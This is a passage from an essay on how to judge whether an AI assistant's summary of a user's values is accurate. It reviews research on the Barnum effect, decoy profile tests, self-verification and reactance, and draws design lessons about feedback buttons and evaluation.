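The last factor is whether people are told that a description is specifically about them. In 1972 the psychologists Snyder and Larson gave people the same description, telling some that it came from their own test and others that it was generally true of people. The first group found it more accurate. Several later experiments repeated the result, though two others found no significant difference. When researchers asked people to rate "their" description both for themselves and for people in general, they thought it was truer of themselves. A chatbot's summary is always presented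 as personal in this way, because users know it is based on their own chats.

The supposed source of a profile made little difference to how people rated it. People accepted computer printouts about as readily as handwritten profiles. Profiles from inexperienced students scored 4.05 out of 5, and profiles from a psychologist scored 4.38. A satirical test scored 3.84 and a serious one 4.06, although those groups had only 13 and 16 people, too few to rule out a real difference. In another experiment, the shortest of three questionnaires got the best ratings for accuracy and depth. An expert's status seemed to matter mainly for bad news, which people accepted more readily from someone important.

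Forer's subtitle calls his experiment a "demonstration of gullibility", which Dickson and Kelly think is unfair. They argue that people accept many Barnum statements "because they do fit", and because they have nothing to compare them with. Hardly anyone would accept a statement that they had one brown eye and one grey eye. The 38 students who said they were self-critical were probably right.

This is a good defence of the students, but it doesn't make their approval any better as evidence for the questionnaire. A profile's statements can be true of someone even if the system didn't learn them from that person. The students' mistake was to conclude that the test worked because the profile fit them. A student's agreement may be decent evidence that she is self-critical, but it is almost no evidence that the questionnaire detected this, because she would have agreed with the same sentence if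 Forer had thrown her answers away.

Value models have an advantage here if they rank values, as Forer thought descriptions of individuals should. Many people would reject the statement "Recognition for success matters more to you than looking after the people close to you", so Ines's acceptance of it is stronger evidence that it fits her than her acceptance of a sentence that praised both.

### Online tests, fake AI and a random needle

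The effect hasn't faded since 1949. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (*Teaching of Psychology*, 2024) reports a much larger classroom version, in which 2,269 psychology students took a short fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. Eighty-five percent rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. Forer's students had also rated their test too generously. These figures don't measure how many of the 2,269 students would have accepted each statement about themselves, but they make it very unlikely that Forer just had an unusually trusting class.

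Researchers at MIT and Microsoft ran a similar study with AI. For *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people gave their date, time and place of birth, took a short personality test, and invested a virtual $10,000 over ten rounds of a game. Each person read three predictions about how they would invest in future, one supposedly from AI, one from astrology and one from personality psychology. They expected the predictions to be personalised, but the researchers had prepared them all in advance.

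Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would get above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Within each half, the three predictions made the same claims and differed mainly in their openings. The astrological one began with the Moon approaching Saturn, while the AI one began with a promise to turn "clicks, likes, and digital whispers" into a map of future choices. Participants then rated statements such as "The prediction is accurate" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

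Participants rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI ones, but their ratings for AI and personality psychology didn't differ significantly. Since the claims were the same, the gap between AI and astrology must have come from the label and the opening. People with more positive attitudes to AI found its predictions more valid, by about 0.4 points for every ten points on an attitude scale from 4 to 40. Analytic thinkers weren't noticeably more sceptical.

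The content mattered more than the source. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gives the averages across all three sources:

| Quality rated | Favourable predictions | Unfavourable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 |

The gap between favourable and unfavourable predictions was largest for personalisation. People thought the favourable predictions were more about them, although none of the predictions were. All four averages for the unfavourable predictions were below 4, the middle of the scale, so Lee and colleagues' conclusion that people generally found the fictitious predictions convincing holds only for the favourable ones.

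The gap could reflect accuracy as well as flattery. Participants had just spent ten rounds investing, and if most of them had played fairly carefully, "rational" described them better than "impulsive". The experiment shows that people will accept a prediction that isn't based on their data, but some of the predictions they accepted may have been correct by chance.

Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI ones, and they describe belief in AI as a kind of "rational superstition". The correlation is weak support for that, because each participant judged the same claim three times, and someone who really was a rational investor had good reason to agree each time. Better evidence is that people with stronger paranormal beliefs, measured by a separate questionnaire, rated the AI predictions as more valid.

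People are hard to predict, so believing a forecast about one's future investments is perhaps understandable. Users also trusted a machine that was supposed to measure something they already knew. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge moved between negative and positive, and a note explained that an algorithm was assessing their writing.

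The algorithm ignored the meaning of what users wrote. Springer and colleagues had programmed it to drift slowly in one direction and to nudge the needle at random for every word of more than four letters, so that it seemed to skip uninformative words such as "the" and "of". They report that users may place "an inordinate amount of trust" in such a system. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't give a false-acceptance rate, but it suggests that a system can appear perceptive just by reacting at the right moments. If Ines watched a chart of her values shift as she typed about her sister, the timing alone might persuade her that the assistant had understood.

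### Telling a real profile from a false one

In all of these experiments, people had only generic feedback to judge, so they couldn't show whether they could recognise a good profile. Other researchers therefore added real profiles. The results were more encouraging, but they depended heavily on which question the researchers asked.

Dickson and Kelly describe a 1984 experiment in which Harris and Greene compared three kinds of feedback: a real profile from a personality test, the California Psychological Inventory (CPI); a generic Barnum profile; and a deliberately inaccurate profile made by inverting the person's CPI scores. Students rated the generic profile as more accurate than the real one, but less individual.

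The accuracy result should worry anyone who improves a value model by asking users how accurate it is, because the easiest way to raise the score would be to make the profiles vaguer. Dickson and Kelly similarly warn that clients' praise can teach clinicians to give general interpretations instead of precise ones.

Asking people whether a profile fits them as individuals can easily expose a generic profile, but it doesn't show whether a distinctive profile fits the person reading it. In 1977 Greene asked students whether a generic description fitted them as unique people, and they said that it didn't and that it would suit their classmates just as well. In the 1984 experiment, however, the inverted profiles also seemed more individual than the generic one.

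Asking people to choose between profiles directly is a better test. In a 1979 study by Greene and colleagues, students saw their real CPI profile beside an inverted one and had to say which was theirs. Final-year and graduate students could do this reliably, but a group of 17 second-year students could not. The researchers repeated the test with more second-years and added an aptitude test of skills such as verbal and spatial reasoning. These students recognised both their real personality profile and their real aptitude profile more often than chance. The success rates for personality in the two experiments weren't significantly different, so the first group of second-years had probably been too small to show the effect.

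The second-years were better at recognising their abilities than their personalities, which makes sense because school had given them years of marks. People don't get marks for how much they value tradition or independence, so recognising their values may be more like recognising their personalities, or even harder.

A stranger's profile is harder to spot than an inverted one, such as Yun and colleagues' reversed charts, because some of it will fit. In *Science versus the Stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) used strangers' profiles to compare a personality test with astrology. Their 52 college students took the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which measures five broad traits, and gave their birth details for a computer-generated horoscope. Each student then tried to tell their own personality summary from a bogus one, and did the same with their horoscope.

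Students recognised their own personality summaries more often than chance would predict, but not their own horoscopes. Vyse, in his magazine column *Behavior & Belief*, reports that they chose their own horoscope over another student's 46% of the time, when guessing would have produced about 50%. Their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds of profile, so ratings alone would have made astrology seem valid. Only the choice between real and bogus profiles distinguished the two methods.

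The comparison wasn't perfectly fair. In a critique of the study, the astrologer Robert Currey points out that the horoscopes contained 29 statements while the personality summaries covered only five traits, which may have made the horoscopes harder to judge. He adds that among students who rated one horoscope more accurate overall than the other, 55% favoured the real one. With so few people, 55% is too close to half to mean much, but a study this small could easily have missed a small effect.

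### What a decoy adds

A decoy is a false, reversed or borrowed profile shown beside the real one. People may approve of a profile shown alone whether or not it is good, as Forer's students did. But when the profile is shown beside a decoy, people should choose it more often if it is good.

In *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, the physicist Shawn Carlson (1983) gave people three CPI profiles, their own and two from strangers, and asked which fitted them best. A control group chose from similar sets in which none of the three profiles was their own. For this group, the "correct" answer was the profile that belonged to someone in the first group.

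| Who chose | People | Chose the target profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profile's owner | 56 | 25 | 44.6% |
| Someone else | 50 | 21 | 42.0% |

If the owners had been guessing, about 19 of them would have chosen their own profile, and there would have been only about a 5% chance of 25 or more doing so. Strangers chose the same profiles almost as often as the owners did. Some of those profiles may have been more attractive than the ones beside them. Without the strangers as a control group, we might have concluded that people have a modest ability to recognise themselves.

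The likelihood ratio of a choice is the owners' rate divided by the strangers' rate, which is about 1.06. If a profile had a 50% chance of being the person's own before they chose it, their choice would raise that chance to only 51.5%. If 45 owners and 17 strangers had chosen the target, the ratio would have been about 2.4, and the same choice would have raised the chance to 70%. The person would have said "this one is me" in both cases, so we can tell how strong that evidence is only by comparing owners with people who could choose a profile that wasn't theirs.

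The horoscopes did even worse. Of the 83 people whose own horoscope was among the three, 28 (34%) chose it. In the control group, where people had a different birth date from the horoscope's owner, 42 of 94 (45%) chose that same horoscope. Carlson put the difference down to chance.

Carlson did not count this as evidence against astrology, because the same people had also failed to recognise their CPI profiles. If people can't pick out a description that is right, their failure to pick out a horoscope can't show whether the horoscope is right. Likewise, before researchers treat a rejection as evidence against a value profile, they should check that people accept a profile the researchers have independent reason to trust.

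Carlson suggested several reasons for the failure with the CPI. People may have struggled to read the graphs, which showed 18 scales, or the test may measure traits that people don't notice in themselves. They may have recognised an unwelcome truth and chosen a different profile to avoid admitting it. Or they may not know themselves very well. The first problem would be easy to fix, unlike the last, but the results don't show which explanation is right. The experiment was also small. Carlson calculated that his data ruled out a success rate above 57%, so the true rate could still be well above the one in three expected from guessing.

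Greene and colleagues had got a better result with the same personality test. Carlson seems not to have known about their work, since he wrote that no such study had ever been done. The difference may be due to luck, the students Greene's team recruited, or the decoys. Greene's students had to reject the opposite of their own profile, whereas Carlson's participants had to reject the profiles of two other people, each of whom might have resembled them on half of the scales. Someone who knows that she is more outgoing than average can reject her opposite profile but may still be unable to tell her own from those of two other people.

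The choice of decoy for a value model should depend on how the system will use the profile. If the system only has to identify whether Ines is broadly ambitious, an inverted profile is a reasonable test. If it has to choose between her work dinner and her sister's dinner, the decoy should match her real profile except that it ranks family above recognition. A stranger's profile is somewhere between these two, with the advantage that its statements are as realistic as those in the real one. A generic profile shows how much approval the system would get if it had learned nothing about her.

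Carlson also asked people to choose the best version of each of a horoscope's five sections, which covered subjects such as relationships and career. In the first few envelopes returned, people who preferred a horoscope overall had also preferred nearly all of its sections. He couldn't be sure that they had judged the sections independently, so he discarded the section answers. A yes to each of nineteen values could have the same weakness, even if Forer was right that specific questions are better than general ones.

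In another part of the study, astrologers received a birth chart and three CPI profiles, and had to pick the profile that belonged to the person with that chart. They had predicted they would be right at least half the time. Over 116 charts they were right 34% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would produce. This is much stronger evidence against astrology than the owners' failure, because it doesn't depend on whether people can recognise themselves in a description.

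### What a correct choice proves about one person

Even a very successful decoy test evaluates the method overall rather than any one user's profile. If 100 users each see their real value profile and a stranger's, and 80 choose the real one, the system has clearly learned something, because guessing alone would produce about 50 correct choices. But we would expect the same result if 60 people recognised their profile and the other 40 guessed, with 20 of them guessing correctly. If Ines is one of the 80, we can't tell from her answer whether she recognised her profile or guessed.

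Her profile might also contain serious mistakes even if she did recognise it, because it only had to fit her better than the stranger's did. She could easily choose a profile that was right about her independence and her dislike of tradition but had recognition and family the wrong way round. The 20 users who chose the stranger's profile may still have had accurate profiles of their own. Some may have misread the chart, and some may have preferred the person they saw in the other profile.

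Testing Ines again with new decoys would help to rule out luck. If she picked her own profile ten times out of ten, we could be confident that something in it was distinctively hers. But she might be recognising the same detail every time, so we still wouldn't know whether the rest of the profile was distinctive.

Currey objects that people can easily pick out their own profile when it repeats answers they gave. Someone who has just ticked that they are confident at parties will expect a high score for being outgoing, and will pick the profile that has one. Currey is defending astrology, which doesn't use such answers, but his objection is sound. Wyman and Vyse's students may have recognised what they had said about themselves an hour or a week earlier. That would show that the test had summarised their answers correctly, which would be good evidence if the standard were matching people's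 own reports. It wouldn't show that the test had revealed anything new, or that their answers were true.

Carlson's participants had also answered the 480 questions behind their profiles, but still couldn't reliably pick out their own profiles. So people don't always recognise their own answers, especially when a test has turned them into scores on a graph.

A value model that learns from conversations doesn't repeat questionnaire answers, but its profiles can include other details that people recognize. If only one of two profiles mentions a promotion and a sister, Ines will know it is hers without reading about her values. To test the model's inference rather than her memory, both profiles would have to mention the promotion and the sister, and differ only in which they rank as more important to her.

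## Why people prefer descriptions that match their self-image

People who pick out their own profile may only be recognising what they already believe about themselves. The social psychologist William Swann argues that people also want others to confirm those beliefs, including the unflattering ones. If he is right, Ines's acceptance of a summary is mostly evidence of how well it matches her self-image, and it is only as good a guide to her values as that self-image is.

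### What an insecure person does with a compliment

Suppose a man thinks he is awkward in company, and a colleague tells him he is charming. According to self-enhancement theory, people want to think well of themselves, so he will welcome the compliment. A stronger version predicts that he will want it more than a confident man would, because he has less self-esteem. Swann's rival theory, self-verification, predicts that he will prefer a colleague who also finds him awkward.

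A man who thinks he is awkward might have good reasons to reject a compliment on his social skills. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) argues that a stable self-image helps people predict how others will treat them and decide how to act. *Identity Negotiation* (Swann, 1987) adds that people who know they lack an ability may resist being told they have it, because believing it could lead them to take on something they will fail at. If the awkward man believed the compliment, he might agree to give a wedding speech and do it badly.

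Both theories predict that confident people will like praise, so researchers can only tell the theories apart by studying people with a low opinion of themselves, which many didn't do. Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have a positive self-image, so people who seem to like flattery may instead like having their self-image confirmed. The same may be true of people who like flattering generic profiles.

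### Accurate but unpleasant

In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) recruited 106 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a larger group on a test of social self-esteem. Each student read a speech aloud in front of a soundproof one-way mirror, believing that an evaluator was watching. Five minutes later, the experimenter brought in a handwritten note. The researchers had written the notes in advance, describing the student as either socially confident or anxious and unsure around strangers. The students then rated the note's accuracy and filled in a mood checklist, on which higher scores here mean a better mood.

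| Student's view of own social skills | Note | Accuracy (5 to 45) | Mood (0 to 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Favourable | 32.5 | 67.1 |
| Positive | Unfavourable | 10.5 | 55.1 |
| Negative | Favourable | 20.6 | 59.9 |
| Negative | Unfavourable | 29.2 | 52.0 |

Students with a negative view of their social skills found the unfavourable note more accurate than the favourable one and its writer more competent, but it also put them in a worse mood. A designer could therefore get opposite results from the same users by asking "Is this accurate?" instead of offering a heart to click.

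Other laboratories found a similar split. Jussim, Yen and Aiello (1995), in *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, gave 172 people good or bad feedback on an anagrams test. The results generally supported a model in which how people feel depends on how flattering the feedback is, while how accurate they think it is depends on how well it matches their self-image. In two studies of students, Stake (1982), in *Reactions to Positive and Negative Feedback*, found that mood depended on the feedback and not on self-esteem. Stake's first study, with 236 people, was a partial exception to the split, because flattery also affected accuracy ratings much more than self-image did.

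The order of the questions also affected the results. When students filled in the mood checklist first, those with a favourable note scored 14.7 points higher than those with an unfavourable one. When they judged accuracy first, the gap shrank to 5 points. Swann and colleagues couldn't tell whether the judging had calmed the students or a few minutes had passed.

The unfavourable note probably did fit the students with a negative self-image better. Observers who watched the speeches rated these students as less sociable and confident than the others, and could guess better than chance who had low self-esteem. So when the students called the note accurate, they may have been recognising a fact as well as protecting a belief. They didn't despise themselves, either, as their average self-esteem score was only two points below the middle of the scale.

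### Choosing between an admirer and a critic

Rating a note has no consequences for the rater, so Swann, Alan Stein-Seroussi and Brian Giesler (1992) had participants with positive or negative self-views choose between meeting an evaluator who had praised them and one who had criticised them. The participants thought aloud into a tape recorder as they decided. Swann (2005), in *The self and identity negotiation*, quotes one participant with low self-esteem who liked the favourable evaluation but doubted that it was correct. This participant chose the critic, who seemed to know more about them.

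That explanation is more useful than the study's statistics. Kwang and Swann report that the study had 81 people, and they give each theory's effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect. The correlation was 0.13 for preferring a matching evaluator and 0.14 for preferring a favourable one. Both are small, and with 81 people either could be due to chance. Kwang and Swann give the same two numbers for a different study of 227 people, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

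Swann refers to more than a dozen replications of the preference for self-verifying partners, but the results vary a lot. In the five studies of evaluator choice that Kwang and Swann kept in their final analysis, the effect of self-verification ranged from 0 to 0.50 and averaged 0.17. The effect of 0 came from Rudich, Sedikides and Gregg's experiment with 148 people. So people with a negative self-image sometimes choose critics, but a designer can't assume they will.

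Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert (1990), in *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise*, distracted some participants while they chose an evaluator. The distracted participants picked favourable evaluators, even when the praise went beyond their own opinion of themselves. The others picked evaluators who saw them as they saw themselves. Swann's explanation is that people can tell at once whether feedback is pleasant, but have to recall what they think of themselves before they can judge whether it matches. In the third experiment, which Kwang and Swann list as having 51 participants, the effect of self-verification was 0.30.

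If Ines dismisses a pop-up summary of her values while running for a train, her response will depend more on whether the summary flatters her, whereas if she reads it on a quiet evening, her response will depend more on whether it matches her self-image. The evening response is better evidence of what she believes about herself, but it is better evidence of her values only if those beliefs are accurate.

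### Which motive is stronger

Kwang and Swann combined the studies that had tested both theories on people with known self-images. These are the average effects after they removed studies that they thought unfair or incomparable:

| Response to feedback | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of all kinds | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Judgements of accuracy alone | 15 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
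| Feelings | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Choice of feedback or evaluator | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Of the measures in the table, accuracy judgements are the closest to accepting a value model, and the two motives have about equal effects on them. That result depends on the exclusion of four studies. Before they were removed, self-enhancement had the larger effect, 0.27 compared with 0.20. Kwang and Swann report that self-enhancement was significantly stronger for accuracy, but the number of participants in that test shows that it included the four studies.

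They also overstate how certain the other differences are. To calculate the margin of error, they divided the variation between studies by the square root of the number of participants instead of the number of studies. After a rough correction, the differences for feelings and relationships are still clear, but those for judgements of all kinds and for choice of feedback could easily be due to chance. Swann was reviewing his own theory, but the conclusion that neither motive is always stronger still holds despite these problems.

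How people react to a chatbot's criticism might depend on the risk of rejection. People in dating relationships, which a bad opinion may end, were happier with partners who saw them favourably. Married people were happier, and less likely to divorce, when their spouses' views of their specific traits, such as intelligence, matched their views of themselves. In an experiment by Rudich and Vallacher, people with a negative self-image stopped choosing critics when the critic seemed likely to reject them. An assistant can't leave its user, so users should find it easier to accept its criticism, provided that the criticism matches what they already think of themselves. These studies used human evaluators, so this is only a prediction about AI.

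Most of Yun and colleagues' participants preferred the chart based on their own questionnaire answers to the AI's chart. Self-verification could explain this, but so could accurate self-knowledge. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to find people whose self-image was wrong.

### When people can answer back

In most of these experiments, people could respond to feedback only by filling in a form. Swann and Hill (1982) let some participants reply. Each participant played a game with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers, and the two took turns as leader and assistant. During a break, the experimenter asked them to decide who would lead next. The partner then remarked that the participant seemed either dominant or submissive.

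When a partner called people dominant or submissive, those who agreed with the description more or less accepted it. Those who disagreed objected strongly and then became especially dominant if they saw themselves as dominant, or especially submissive if they saw themselves as submissive.

Some participants could not respond because the researchers ended the interaction after the remark. Everyone then rated their own dominance. Those who had been able to argue with the remark barely changed their view of themselves, while the others shifted towards what the partner had told them.

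Kwang and Swann give a correlation of 0.47 for resistance to the remark, with no effect of flattery, but they base it on only 24 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The remarks contradicted the participants' views of themselves but may not have been false, because Swann and Hill didn't establish who was really dominant. Someone with a false self-image would presumably have objected just as much.

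Someone who shares a person's self-image can help them keep it when feedback contradicts it. Swann describes an experiment he ran with Predmore on couples who had been together for an average of 18 months. One partner took a bogus personality test, received results that contradicted their self-image, and then spent five minutes with either the other partner or a stranger. Partners who already agreed with the person's self-image helped protect it, but strangers didn't. The effect was as strong for people with low self-esteem who had been praised as for people with high self-esteem who had been criticized. If Ines shows her summary to a friend who has always thought of her as devoted to her family, she'll probably become more certain that the summary is wrong, even if it's accurate.

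People do sometimes change their self-image when feedback contradicts it. *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback* (Brotzeller and Gollwitzer, 2024) reports four studies with a total of 1,438 participants. People's view of themselves changed more when the feedback was further from it, and more when the feedback was worse than their own view than when it was better. An unflattering value model that gives its user no way to respond may therefore be especially likely to change how the user sees themselves.

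### What a "that's wrong" button records

A "that's wrong" button collects corrections, and Swann and Hill's results suggest that it may also keep the description from influencing the user's later answers. If an assistant displays Ines's summary for a month with no way to dispute it and then asks whether it fits her, she may say yes because she has come to accept it. We could then learn very little from the h and f of that answer about what the system had learned from her chats. It would be better to ask her on the first day and let her object at once.

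One click to disagree may not be enough, though. Swann and Hill's participants could talk to the person who had misjudged them and show that person what they were really like. A button that turns grey and changes nothing might feel more like the study's other condition, in which people couldn't reply. A text box followed by a visible correction would be closer to the condition that worked, but Swann and Hill tested nothing like either design.

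Users' behavior after they press the button can also mislead the system. Suppose Ines rejects the claim that recognition matters more to her than family, and over the next three days asks the assistant to help her plan her sister's birthday, book a visit home and choose a present. These requests may reflect how much she cares about her family, but she may also be trying to disprove the claim, as the self-described leaders did when their partner called them submissive. A system that keeps learning from her messages should give those three days less weight, at least until it can compare them with an ordinary week.

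Some users who disagree with the summary won't press the button to object. Swann describes an experiment with Ely in which interviewers asked people leading questions based on a false idea of how outgoing those people were. People who were unsure how outgoing they were tended to go along when the interviewer seemed certain, while people who were sure resisted and eventually changed the interviewer's mind. An assistant that states its conclusions confidently could lead users who are unsure of their values to go along in the same way. The button would then mostly collect objections from people with firm opinions of themselves, who aren't necessarily the people the system has described wrongly. Asking users how sure they are of their values before showing them the summary would help distinguish those who have considered it and agree from those who are just going along.

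### Rejected for being right

If people accept descriptions because they match their self-image, they will reject an accurate description when their self-image is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a system must predict whether recognition or family matters more to each user. Users accept a description that matches their self-image 90% of the time, and one that contradicts it 30% of the time. Suppose also that the system's mistakes are independent of users' mistakes about themselves, and that the system has a 50% chance of being correct before anyone answers.

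| Users whose self-image is right | Hit rate (h) | False-acceptance rate (f) | Chance the model is correct after a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.42 | 65% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 45% | 58% |

In the first row, most people know themselves, so their answers are useful. In the second row, users are just as sincere and consistent, but their answers are not evidence for or against the model. In the third row, a user's "no" is evidence that the model is right. This requires people to be wrong about themselves more often than right, which is unlikely for values in general but could be true of a particular value that almost everyone likes to claim.

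This doesn't justify ignoring users' objections. Users also reject a model when it is wrong, and a company can't tell from the rejection alone whether the error is in the model or in the user's self-image. It needs independent evidence of how accurate people are about the value in question. Two participants in Yun and colleagues' study thought the AI had captured something their self-reports missed, but nobody had such evidence for them.

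Inferring people's values from their choices instead of their answers helps only partly, because people also act on their self-image. Swann cites a 1972 experiment by Marecek and Mettee, who told people with low self-esteem that they had succeeded at a task. Those who were certain of their low opinion of themselves then did badly, apparently on purpose. If Ines is sure that she is a family person, she may turn down a work dinner she would have loved, and a system that tracks her calendar will learn her self-image from that choice too.

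The bias could grow over time. Swann and Pelham found that students were more likely to plan a change of roommate if the roommate's opinion of them didn't match their own. This effect was as strong in students with a low opinion of themselves, who wanted to leave roommates who thought well of them, as it was in confident students whose roommates thought badly of them. If users leave value models for the same reason, those who stay will be the ones whose models match their self-image, and the company's approval rate among long-term users will rise even if the models have not improved.

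### Can other people know someone's values better?

All of this depends on how often people are wrong about themselves. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire compared how well people know themselves with how well others know them. 165 people rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. The participants then took behavioural tests, which Vazire used to check whose ratings were right.

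She predicted the results from two properties of a trait: how hard it is for others to see, and how evaluative it is, meaning how much more desirable one end is than the other. People should have an advantage in judging their own hard-to-see traits, but should be less accurate about their highly evaluative ones. The participants were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, which people can hide. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. Everyone, including strangers, was about equally good at judging traits related to extraversion, which are easy to see and less evaluative.

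Values are hard for others to observe, and people care how their own values look, so Vazire's reasoning doesn't clearly favour either self-judgement or the judgement of others. A friend can see that Ines went to the work dinner but not whether she went for recognition or for money, which gives Ines an advantage in judging her own motives. But few people would be happy to learn that they put recognition before their family, so Vazire's reasoning also gives us reason to distrust how Ines ranks the two. We might trust people more about less loaded values, such as novelty or tradition, than about power or caring.

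A chat assistant can also observe different things from the friends in Vazire's study. It has read all four drafts of Ines's post about the award, while her friends saw only the finished one. This reduces the advantage Ines has from knowing things about herself that others can't see, though the assistant still hasn't seen how she behaves at her sister's table. If Vazire's account also applies to values, an assistant is most likely to judge one of Ines's values more accurately than she does when that value is flattering to claim and comes up often in her private writing.

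Vazire could check her participants' ratings against test results, but no comparable test exists for values. A correct model of Ines's values could be one that predicts what she will choose or one that she endorses on reflection. By the first definition, other people can certainly know her better than she does, and a record of her choices in her next fifty clashes would show it. By the second, an observer may guess her verdict before she reaches it but can't overrule it. A researcher who finds that friends describe someone's values "better" has to state whether the friends were right about what the person chooses or about what the person endorses.

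Friends' opinions are also less independent than they seem. Swann reports a correlation of 0.65 between how favorably people preferred their friends to see them and how favorably their friends did see them. If Ines chose her friends partly because they see her as a family person, their agreement is weaker evidence that she is one. Strangers reading her anonymized chats would avoid this problem, but they would miss everything she never typed.

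## Why people push back when told what they want

A person can reject a description that fits both their values and their self-image because it came from someone else. The psychologist Jack Brehm called the motive behind such refusals reactance. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) retells his example of Mr Smith, who often plays golf on Sunday afternoons and occasionally tinkers in his workshop instead. One Sunday Mrs Smith tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house. Golf loses its appeal, and he now most wants to spend the afternoon in his workshop. Mrs Smith was right about his usual preference, so his refusal is poor evidence of how much he likes golf.

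### From a threat to a refusal

Brehm published the theory in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, divide it into four steps:

1. People believe they are free to do something. They have to know that the option exists and feel able to take it.
2. Something removes that freedom, as a ban does, or threatens it, as pressure from another person does.
3. The threat arouses reactance, the motive to get the freedom back.
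4. They try to restore the freedom, most directly by doing what the threat discouraged.

Suppose Ines's assistant writes, "You'll want the work dinner, so I've accepted the invitation." Until then she thought she could choose between that and her sister's dinner. She might now go to her sister's, or she might restore her freedom indirectly by encouraging a colleague to skip the work dinner. She might also turn against the assistant, or find her sister's dinner more attractive than before. Clicking "that's wrong" would be the easiest response, so reactance may affect clicks more than choices that require giving something up.

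Reactance is stronger when the threat is severe, when people think someone is trying to persuade them, and when the threat is aimed at them personally. For example, an order from a boss arouses more reactance than a shop running out of an ice cream flavour. A summary of someone's values is very personal, so it may arouse strong reactance too.

A summary can provoke resistance without giving an order. Rosenberg and colleagues note that even a positive label such as "mother" may arouse reactance if it feels limiting. They also cite a 2001 study by Kray and colleagues in which openly mentioning gender stereotypes before a negotiation led people to act against them. Mentioning a stereotype is closer to showing someone a value model than Mrs Smith's announcement is, although a stereotype describes a group and Ines's summary is meant to describe only her.

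### Anger and counter-arguments

Brehm thought reactance couldn't be measured directly, so early researchers inferred it from what people did. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested several ways of measuring it and got the best results by treating it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. In a typical experiment, people read a message and rate their anger on four items. Researchers then either count the arguments people raise against the message or ask how much they argued with it. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested 955 people's responses to advice and found that the data fitted the predicted order, threat first and then reactance, better than the alternatives.

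This measure has a weakness when the message describes the reader. A researcher using Dillard and Shen's method would count P1's complaint about the kebab, in Yun and colleagues' study, as a negative thought and perhaps as a sign of reactance, although it was a reasonable point about evidence. Researchers would also have to ask whether people felt that the description limited their choices, because someone who argues without feeling limited is probably just disagreeing.

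The wording of a persuasive message has a small average effect on reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies of persuasive messages and reports a correlation of 0.20 between using forceful rather than mild language and reactance. A randomly chosen reader of a forceful message would show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of a mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. Describing gains instead of losses had no significant effect.

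Anger correlated with persuasion at −0.23, and negative thoughts at −0.18. Some of the link with anger may run the other way, since people who already disagree with a message have more reason to get angry at it. Even if anger caused all of it, multiplying the correlation between forceful wording and anger by the one between anger and persuasion gives only about −0.05. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and also found that results varied a lot from study to study. People can respond in opposite ways without an average like this showing it.

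### The granola bar that experts advised against

Fitzsimons and Lehmann's experiments show this. They gave students at the University of Pennsylvania the taste ratings and calorie counts of four granola bars. Bar C tasted best and was clearly better than one of its rivals. The students then read that *Health and Fitness* magazine strongly recommended bar C or strongly recommended against it, and chose a bar. A fourth experiment did the same with cars and *Car and Driver* magazine.

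| Experiment | Group | Chose the attractive option after advice for it | After advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (130 students) | All who read expert advice about it | 70.6% | 92.9% |
| 2 (90 students) | Might receive the bar they chose | 65.2% | 95.0% |
| 2 | Might receive a bar picked at random | 75.0% | 44.4% |
| 3 (119 students) | More reactant half | 53.3% | 79.3% |
| 3 | Less reactant half | 62.5% | 35.7% |
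| 4, cars (99 students) | More reactant half | 47.1% | 92.0% |
| 4 | Less reactant half | 52.9% | 51.9% |

In the second experiment, students defied the magazine only when their choice could affect which bar they got. This fits Brehm's first step, because the students who would get a random bar had no freedom to defend. These students treated the magazine's advice as information and mostly followed it.

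In their third and fourth experiments, Fitzsimons and Lehmann divided students by their answers to a questionnaire with items such as "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted". The more reactant half went against the advice in both experiments. The less reactant half followed it when choosing granola bars and ignored it when choosing cars. Overall, 58% of students in the granola experiment chose bar C after either recommendation, so a researcher who looked only at the total would have concluded that the magazine's advice had no effect.

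Students who defied the advice in the second experiment were also more confident, averaging 9.5 out of 10 compared with about 7.3 in the other groups, though they were less satisfied with the experience of choosing. So if Ines rejects her summary with great confidence, that confidence could come from her values or from her irritation.

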